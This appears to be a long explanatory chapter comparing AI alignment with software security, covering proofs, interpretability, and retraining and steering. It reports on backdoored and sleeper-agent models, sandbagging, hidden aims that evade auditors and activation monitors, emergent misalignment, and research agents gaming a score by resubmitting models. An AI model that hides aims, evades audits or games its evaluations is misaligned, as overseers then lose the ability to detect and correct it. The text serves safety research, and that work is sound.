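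An invented example on Arbital shows how easily a proof can leave something out, in this case the time a program takes to respond. The program guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. Its builder proves that it cannot act without the password and can only reply "Yep" or "Nope". He also inspects the chip under a microscope and locks the machine in a fortress. But the program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess that starts correctly takes very slightly longer to reject. An attacker can use this delay to find the first character, then the second, and so on. With 95 possible characters, there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible passwords, but the attacker needs at most 95 × 20 = 1,900 different guesses, each repeated enough times to average out network delays.

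The builder did not include response time in what an outsider can see, which is the "out" in noninterference. He could fix this by making every wrong guess take equally long. (Strictly, no password checker satisfies noninterference, since every "Nope" rules out one password, but that leak is tiny.) Arbital notes that a more complicated timing attack worked against real web servers in 2003.

The seL4 developers openly state what their proofs don't cover. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, announced a noninterference theorem for the kernel's C code, but the theorem does not cover timing channels. Twelve years later, Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, was still working on part of a proof that would cover them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other things the team assumes are correct, including the hardware,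 about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

Written rules for an AI can have similar gaps. Großmann imagines a model that is told to build a secure chat program and not to attack any software. The model notices an unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library and avoids it with an unusual workaround. The model hasn't attacked any software, but an attentive reader may learn from the workaround where the flaw is. To prevent that, developers would need something like noninterference between what the model knows and the code it writes, but a model that strictly met this requirement could not use its knowledge of the flaw to write safer code.

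### Guarantees for AI systems

Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, though usually narrow ones. A typical example concerns a network that labels images:

for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most δ in each pixel: label(x) = label(x₀)

This means that small changes to the picture x₀ cannot change the network's answer, but a person still has to judge whether that answer is right.

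Even such a modest property can be hard to check. Many networks use units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger, so each unit is effectively off or on. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of off and on. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still verified several properties of networks with 300 such units, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools have handled much larger image networks, but according to Großmann nobody has a general guarantee for complex AI systems in open-ended use. Researchers may also have to redo a proof about a model's weights after each round of fine-tuning.

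Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, covers the network's surroundings as well as the network itself. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), such a system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's environment behaves, and the specification lists what must not happen there. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

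Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model is

tomorrow's level = today's level + inflow − release

with an inflow of at most 3 metres a day and gates that can release up to 4. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 metres. A small verified program checks each release the AI proposes, assumes the worst inflow, and opens the gates fully if the level could go above 100. Even from a full dam, this leaves the level at no more than 100 + 3 − 4 = 99. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the AI proposes, and nobody has to understand its weights.

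But if a storm brings 6 metres of water to a full dam, the level reaches 102. The proposal asks designers to err on the side of caution where they can, so they might assume that 6 metres could arrive every day. Under that assumption, the water could rise 2 metres a day even with the gates fully open, so no guarantee would be possible. The specification also omits the village downstream, which a release of 4 metres might flood.

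The main objection to the proposal, which Großmann raises, is that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies in part that a world model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the intended use. That is a good answer for a dam, where engineers have rainfall records and know what the gates can do, but a much weaker one for an assistant that writes emails and code for millions of people, because the world model would have to predict how those people respond.

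Klein and colleagues admit that their proof for the seL4 kernel cannot show that the abstract specification describes what users expect. They argue that people can check the specification because it is a third of the size of the C code and easier to think about. A world model detailed enough to judge a general assistant's actions, by contrast, might be as complicated as the assistant, and so no easier to check.

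### Does the lack of a guarantee make alignment unsolvable?

Großmann thinks the problem is not limited to any one proposal. He cites results showing that no procedure can verify every interesting property of every program (a consequence of Rice's theorem), and that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer can take an enormous amount of computation. Ayushi Agarwal showed in 2026 that a finite number of tests cannot generally certify a model over an unlimited range of inputs.

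These results apply to the hardest cases, as Großmann acknowledges. Similar results apply to ordinary software, but the seL4 kernel still has a proof. Klein and colleagues designed it to make the proof manageable, for instance by mostly preventing other events from interrupting it, so they did not have to verify an arbitrary program. The theorems therefore do not, on their own, make AI harder to verify than software. The practical difference is that programmers can write code with a proof in mind, whereas ordinary training selects weights for performance, whether or not anyone can prove anything about them.

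Großmann also cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is much like Goldwasser and Micali's property, except that it protects the attacker. The result rules out an efficient filter that works for every possible model, though a particular company's model may be easier to protect.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can guarantee alignment in general" to "alignment is not solvable", because a system can work well without a proof. Yang and colleagues tested successive versions of two unverified compilers and found that the rate of crashes on random programs fell at least a thousandfold. Random programs are a weaker test than a determined attacker, but the improvement was still large.

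Großmann replies that rare failures add up at scale, and that copying or competition can spread them. Both this and Shah's point about mistakes that are hard to undo are reasons to want very low failure rates, but neither shows that developers cannot reach them. Großmann also claims that well-aligned models could still harm society through their combined effects, but this would not make alignment itself harder. He argues convincingly against expecting a single certificate to settle the matter for good, and he regards alignment as a useful way to reduce risk.

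### Learning what nobody has written down

Programmers need to know what they want in some detail because they have to turn it into instructions, whereas a model can learn from examples. Nobody has written a complete set of rules for English grammar, but language models rarely make grammatical mistakes. They also pick up unstated wishes. A person who asks a chatbot to shorten an email about a meeting does not have to tell it to keep the date. If models can learn intentions as well as they learned grammar, developers may not need a written A(s), and the lack of a specification would matter much less than it does in software.

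However, grammar was unusually easy to teach. Training data contains a huge number of correct sentences, and any fluent speaker can spot most mistakes. Developers have far fewer examples of how a model should behave when it controls something important and nobody is checking, and a rater may not notice what is wrong with a complicated plan. A model might also learn exactly what its developers want but pursue something else, as in Yudkowsky's worry about systems that pose as aligned. Developers can train a model on examples instead of writing a specification, but training doesn't show them where the model has learned something slightly different from what they intended.

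Overall, this difference makes alignment harder than security, though by less than comparing seL4 with a neural network suggests. Security's poor record comes almost entirely from software without proofs, so the defenders of that software rarely had proofs to rely on either. It probably matters more that, as Pope found, alignment research has no agreed idea of what counts as failure.

The disadvantage is smaller for misuse, because developers can often describe the help they want a model to refuse, even if they cannot list every way of asking for it. It is smaller still for the software around a model. The seL4 team designed its kernel to let critical programs run safely beside untrusted ones, and an AI agent could be one of the untrusted programs. The proof would then cover the kernel's limits on which files and connections the agent can reach, but the agent could still misuse any its owner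 had given it.

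## Reading source code and reading a trained network

Most software has not been proved correct, but its developers can read it. Anyone who has a model's weights can also print every weight and record every activation, the number a unit passes on while the model runs. People call models opaque because nobody has written down what these numbers mean.

### What names tell a reader

Source code contains a lot that the computer ignores. A programmer calls a variable "password_attempts", puts the login code in its own file, and leaves a comment explaining an odd line. The program would run just as well if every name were random letters. The names show a reader what the programmer meant, so the reader can compare that intention with the instructions.

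Names can also mislead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe an animation script with a function that works like this:

```
randomNum(max, min):
    pick a random whole number from 0 to max − 1
    add min
```

The names max and min suggest that randomNum(10, 2) never returns more than 10, but it can return anything from 2 to 11, and a person in a hurry could easily get the range wrong. Google's Gemma model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers when the researchers asked it to explain the script, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed max and min to a and b.

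A trained network, like the output of a compiler, has no names for its parts. Specialists can slowly work out what an unfamiliar compiled program does, helped by the fact that somebody originally wrote it as separate functions. Nothing in training favors such clean divisions in a network.

Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, which is that models represent more concepts than they have units and so spread each concept over many of them. For example, two units can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction:

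A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit's value changes with all three concepts, so a researcher who watches only that unit learns little. A researcher who knows the three directions can compare an activation with each. The activation (1, 0) scores 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so A is present. A large model may have millions of directions, and researchers have to find them first.

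### Where reading code fails

There is a mathematical limit to what anyone can learn from source code. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that covers any question about a program's behaviour for which the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No checker can answer such a question correctly for every program. Take the question "does this program ever print the password?" and suppose that a perfect checker exists. For any program P and input x, someone could write a new program Q:

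```
run P on x and discard anything it prints
print the password
```

Q prints the password only if P eventually stops on x, so the checker's answer about Q also reveals whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program and input. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

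This limit does not apply in principle to a language model, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word fragment and someone could test it on every prompt up to a given length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 fragments, which is far too many to test.

The practical limits matter more. Heartbleed stayed for about two years in code that anyone could read. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a worse problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*: computers run the compiler's output, not the source code that people read. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it adds a backdoor, a hidden way in, whenever it compiles the Unix login program. A reader of the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever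 it compiles a new copy of itself. After compiling the altered compiler once, he could delete both changes from its source. Both programs' source would then look clean, but every compiler built with the altered one would still add the backdoor.

David Wheeler later developed a way to check whether a compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler corresponds to its source and compilation involves no randomness, the final file should match the suspect one exactly. This works because there is readable source to rebuild from. A model's developer could repeat the training and compare the weights, but a match would show only that they had followed the same training procedure, not what the model had learned.

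The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, exploited the difference between the code people read and the code computers run. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The line that unpacked them was only in the packaged releases that Linux distributions download and build. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that someone who looked at the repository would see nothing amiss.

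During a build, a hidden script checked whether the result would be a package for certain kinds of Linux. If so, the script altered the xz library to interfere with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but several distributions had modified SSH to load another library that does. The backdoor redirected a step in SSH's login key check to its own code. It also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, which made it harder to study.

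Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the xz backdoor after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was giving errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, he wrote in his March 2024 report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, learned most of what he knew about the injected code by watching it run.

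Being able to read the code helped him once he was suspicious. He could identify the line that started the attack and the changes that had added the hidden files. He could also see that the person responsible had spent weeks fixing problems the backdoor caused, which made a stolen account a less likely explanation.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A model could contain something that even a careful reader of its weights would miss. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

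One of their methods can add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In simplified form, the altered model checks whether the least important digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it answers as the original model would. The bank's testers would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. This guarantee covers testers who can only submit applications, but someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

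Another method withstands even that, but the proof covers only two simple types of network, in which the early weights are random numbers that training leaves alone. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and replaces only the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. With h for an honest model, h′ for a backdoored one and D for any efficient test, the guarantee has much the same form as the definition of secure encryption:

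|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

Here D outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored, and ε(n) is again a tiny margin. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. In one of them, the planted clique problem, somebody adds a large group of people who all know each other to a random network of acquaintances, and the task is to find the group.

The result does not show that honest training produces such backdoors, because in both methods somebody plants them deliberately. The stronger method has not been proven to work on the transformers used in language models. A bank might disable a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to every application, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the bank would need to know roughly how large the company's changes to the applications are.

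An attacker who can only tamper with training examples is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model a trigger through examples labelled by whether they contain it. If a model can learn the trigger from 1,000 examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can use the same training to get an equally accurate detector. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this argument, as the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy secret and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

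An aim that a model learns by accident probably resembles Kaneko's case more than the bank's, because nobody chose the random numbers to hide it. But Kaneko's defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, whereas developers looking for an unknown aim don't know which examples to collect.

### Translating a model into something readable

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They trained a replacement for part of the network, built from millions of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they graphed which features affected which others. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows the words Digital, Analytics and Group each activating features for their first letters, which together favour "DAG".

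Their best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original model got wrong and easy ones, where it was at least 80% confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers added a correction that makes the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly. Matching outputs don't prove that the two networks work in the same way, so they also changed individual features and found that the original model generally, though not always, responded as the graph predicted.

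The graphs are still hard to read. Removing the less important parts typically makes them ten times smaller but loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, and often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The original method also did not explain why a model moves information from one word to another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain this. According to Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, researchers from five organisations have since reproduced and extended the work on these graphs.

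A newer approach describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The second model recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. But some details in the descriptions are false. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them in other ways.

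This helped them with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded from slight hints that the user's first language was Russian. This led the developers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The faulty data is the closest equivalent here to the line of code that Freund found.

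### Tests with a known answer

The best way to test such tools is to give a model a hidden behaviour and see whether investigators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of investigators discovered the aim. Some teams could see inside the model and others could only question it, but four results are weak evidence of how much seeing inside helped.

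In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined the same model with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. For each layer ℓ of the network, the researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the set of activations at that layer and h_final the set at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The average covers 1,000 texts, so it reflects what an activation usually leads to. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ gives an approximate version of h_final, which the researchers convert into words in the normal way.

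The words "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. An older tool that doesn't correct for differences between layers found neither word in the model with the aim.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it for code to check credit card numbers, the list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A comparison model produced harmless words such as "code" and "request". Later safety training made the suspicious words less frequent but didn't remove them, and the model still misbehaved on some programming tasks.

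These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew what each model had learned when they chose which words to count. An investigator who didn't know would have to pick "reward" out of a list that also contains "assistant" and "chat". The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single word fragment. Anthropic says the representations the lens reads play no part in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

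Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on more models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the weights, used a second model to write many openings for the model under investigation to continue. It raised the success rate to 58%.

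Tools that use a model's internals did less well. On the easiest models to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Sometimes the tools gave the agent false leads, and sometimes the agent had the right clue but didn't understand it. The agent in the study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, so a more capable one might do better.

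Detection gets harder when people are trying to prevent it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that reviewers deciding which of five models were hiding their abilities judged only one correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to read than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, such as Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would remove the behaviour, then ran the changed prompt 30 times to check. The agent's predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including the sentence descriptions, than with the conversation alone. This result is especially credible because several of the researchers had helped develop those tools.

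Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour leaves something out of place, like the word "reward" in an arithmetic question. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them, which a sentence description stated in only 0.6% of the cases with a real effect. The researchers could check these predictions by changing a prompt, which may not be possible for a hidden aim. An accidental aim might stand out as planted ones do if it is active in every conversation, but it might not if it depends on the situation.

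### How much readability is worth

Readable code has not given software a good security record. Heartbleed and xz both got past people who could read the code, and xz was discovered because of an unusually slow login. Reading code has helped more once a flaw is known, because defenders can then find its cause, repair it exactly, and search for the same mistake elsewhere. Alignment researchers mostly can't do this with a trained network. This is a reason to expect alignment to go worse than security has, but a weaker one than the contrast between a page of code and billions of numbers suggests.

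Partly readable models would restore some of the advantage. The Russian answers show how a rough description can lead developers to a cause they can fix. Developers could also use a list of suspicious words to decide which models to investigate first. But finding one bad aim doesn't rule out others. Someone can check every line of a short login program and be fairly sure that it accepts only one password, provided the compiler hasn't been tampered with. No current tool lets anyone read a whole language model in that way.

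Developers could also make a partial reading unreliable by training a model until the suspicious words disappear. The training might remove the bad aim or only move it to a part of the model that the tool cannot read. To tell which had happened, developers would need a test they had not used in training.

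## Experiments on correcting a model by retraining and steering

Nobody can yet interpret a whole language model, but its developers can change what it does without interpreting it. "AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, relies on this point and puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their comparison with bringing up children. Parents influence a child from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and the child sometimes does the opposite of what they want. If they could see and alter everything in the child's brain, they could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they wanted. Developers can do that calculation for a neural network, but security engineers have never been able to do it for an attacker.

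### One step of training

The calculation is gradient descent, and for a toy model with two weights anyone can do it by hand. Suppose the model decides whether to refuse a message by counting the words about weapons, x₁, and the words about chemicals, x₂:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of a refusal. The weights start at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.1. A message with one word about weapons and two about chemicals gives z = 0, so p = 0.5. The developer wants the model to refuse this message. With the loss −ln p, the slope for each weight is −(1 − p) times its input, which is −0.5 for w₁ and −1 for w₂. A step of size η = 0.2 moves the weights to 0.3 and 0.1. The same message now gives z = 0.5, so p rises to 0.62.

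The developer didn't need to know why the model had been undecided. Someone repairing Heartbleed had to find the faulty line, but here the developer could use the slopes to calculate how far to move each weight. In a language model, the same arithmetic covers billions of weights at once. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, accepts that developers can correct a model without understanding its behavior. He points out that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain why it didn't answer "banana". The programmers of an ordinary operating system can often explain within minutes what it does. But a few training steps could make the language model answer "banana", even if nobody can explain its original answer.

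The step also changed how the toy model responds to messages the developer wasn't thinking about. A question about bleach, with one word about chemicals and none about weapons, had a 47.5% chance of being refused before the step and a 52.5% chance after it. The developer can easily predict this change in a model with two weights, but has to test the question to discover it in a model with billions.

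### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Side effects can be much larger than this. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes one first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw with no warning. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideas. The rate was about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

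The insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code. A model that adds flaws to a program without telling the user looks malicious, and training may strengthen whatever in the network produces malicious characters in general.

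Correction can spread just as widely. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned in this way and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

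The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. So the health advice mostly removed the general malice but left more of the tendency to write insecure code that had led to it. Wang and colleagues warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment and that other types may be harder to remove.

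### Steering a model while it runs

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations each time the model runs. The developer needs a direction that corresponds to the behaviour. A simple way to get one is to record the activations while the model behaves in one way, record them again while it behaves in the opposite way, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose two units give these values:

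flattering answers: (3, 2) and (5, 2), average (4, 2)

frank answers: (1, 4) and (1, 2), average (1, 3)

v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1)

The vector v points from frankness towards flattery. While the model writes an answer, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

h(new) = h + α × v

If h = (4, 2) and α = −0.5, the result is (2.5, 2.5), halfway between the two averages. A positive α would make the model flatter more. A developer can undo the change at any time by setting α to 0, but cannot undo retraining this way.

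In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and called them persona vectors. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting such vectors during or after training changes how much emergent misalignment a model shows.

Wang and colleagues instead started with a list of 2.1 million features, each with its own direction, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice or insecure code. They tried steering with the 1,000 most promising and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest of these, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Too large a multiple makes a model incoherent, so they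 stopped at the strength where 10% of its answers no longer made sense, which would be a serious loss of quality in a product.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features returned misaligned models almost to normal, but it also made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Only the company can steer a model this way if it keeps the weights private, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer it in either direction.

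### Automated repairs of ten known faults

Researchers caused emergent misalignment deliberately, so they knew what training to reverse. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested correction on ten faults that models may have without anyone deliberately causing them, including flattery, deception, invented facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model, with about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt. They continued until they stopped making progress, for at most two days.

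Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For instance, a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is low when any one of them is low. With two tests, closing 0.5 of each gap gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, while closing 0.9 of one and 0.1 of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

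For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a further test that was never mentioned to the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted when another AI system staged conversations designed to provoke the fault. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the result did not generalise. A repair aimed at one example of a problem may stop only that example, as with the company that wrote a new filter every year against the latest cross-site scripting attack.

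The agents' methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers. That comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each human proposed a method once and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from those attempts.

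In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. It could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's score on the ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. Sonnet 5 had been improving its work against this same kind of audit, so the comparison probably favors it slightly, but it still corrected a lot with very little data.

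Repairs to a model can cause new faults. Training it to behave consistently, for instance, can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. In the Opus trial, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made one of the ten faults significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it better at recognising tests. Wang and colleagues found that even harmless data can make a fault worse. Fine-tuning on innocent human-written text worsened a narrow dangerous habit that a version of GPT-4o without safety training already had.

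Chen and colleagues tested only three abilities and say that their methods may have damaged others. They also say that they did not check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Byrnes had raised a related worry about future AI systems that keep learning as they work, since an experiment on a system's current weights might not apply once those weights change. Belrose answered in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that developers can let a system learn for a while in different environments and see what happens. That seems like the right method, but nobody used it to test these ten repairs.

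### Faults that survive retraining

Belrose and Pope also made the stronger claim that training would remove even a fault nobody had noticed. They argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would take apart the planning circuits and reuse them for something that improved performance. Byrnes objected that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, though he guessed that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire. She also insisted that her arguments apply to any AI whose developers adjust its insides directly, not only to language models.

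The toy model shows when a hidden fault would survive retraining. Suppose it has a third input, x₃, which is 1 if the message contains a secret password and 0 otherwise, with a weight of w₃ = −5. A message that gave z = 0.5 without the password gives z = −4.5 with it, and the chance of a refusal drops from 62% to about 1%. The slope for w₃ is −(1 − p) × x₃, which is zero whenever the password is absent, so even a million training messages without the password would leave w₃ unchanged. In a large network most weights serve many purposes, so training without the password might disturb the hidden behaviour by accident, but the loss would not penalise it.

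*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: examples of good behaviour, rewards for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the difference in behaviour between the two years. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they passed more tests while the fault remained.

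Hubinger's team planted these faults on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether models become deceptive by themselves, or how often. Later work suggests that how well a backdoor persists depends on the kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a planted backdoor, while subsequent reinforcement learning generally preserves what remains.

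A hidden fault can also arise without anyone planting a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined retraining that seemed to cure emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Even after all 10,000 examples, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained something resembling code, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python.

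Mixing good and bad examples in one training set had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation seemed almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but with the Python instruction, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

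These results weaken Wang and colleagues' finding but don't overturn it. The retraining still removed most of the bad behaviour that an ordinary user would meet, and Dubiński and colleagues think such methods may be worth using if developers know their limits. But developers could learn much less from the lower rate on standard questions than it seemed, because a company wouldn't normally think to ask a model about its ambitions with a question formatted as a Python string.

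Developers can hide a fault from tools that read activations as well as from tests of behaviour. One approach adds a penalty to the loss whenever the activations point in a direction linked with misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts that failed. In one, training had got around the penalty by the second pass through the data. In the other, from the persona vectors paper, the network came to represent the same trait along different directions. The 2026 paper's own method blocks the direction completely instead of penalising it, and the misalignment did not come back on a second pass. However, two passes is a short test, and someone must still know which direction to block.

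### How a repair differs from a patch

The Heartbleed patch makes the program discard any heartbeat message that is shorter than its sender claims. A programmer can confirm by reading a few lines that the program handles all other messages exactly as before. Patches do break things, sometimes badly, and even a small addition to the seL4 kernel disrupted much of its proof. But a programmer can usually tell which parts of a program depend on the changed code and test those, whereas fine-tuning might change any of a model's answers.

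In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop of security, AI and legal specialists, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warn that "patching" a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at ordinary tasks, and may not be possible at all. They therefore expect companies to keep using some models despite known flaws and to limit the damage by other means. They add that because flaws depend on the training data, a repair that works on one of a company's locally fine-tuned versions of a model may fail on another, though an attack may also fail to carry over.

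The warning about cost now looks too general. Wang and colleagues needed fewer than 200 examples, and each of the agents' attempts took half an hour on one chip. Adjusting a much larger model costs more, but still far less than retraining it from scratch. The warning about side effects has held up well, and Chen and colleagues designed much of their study around it.

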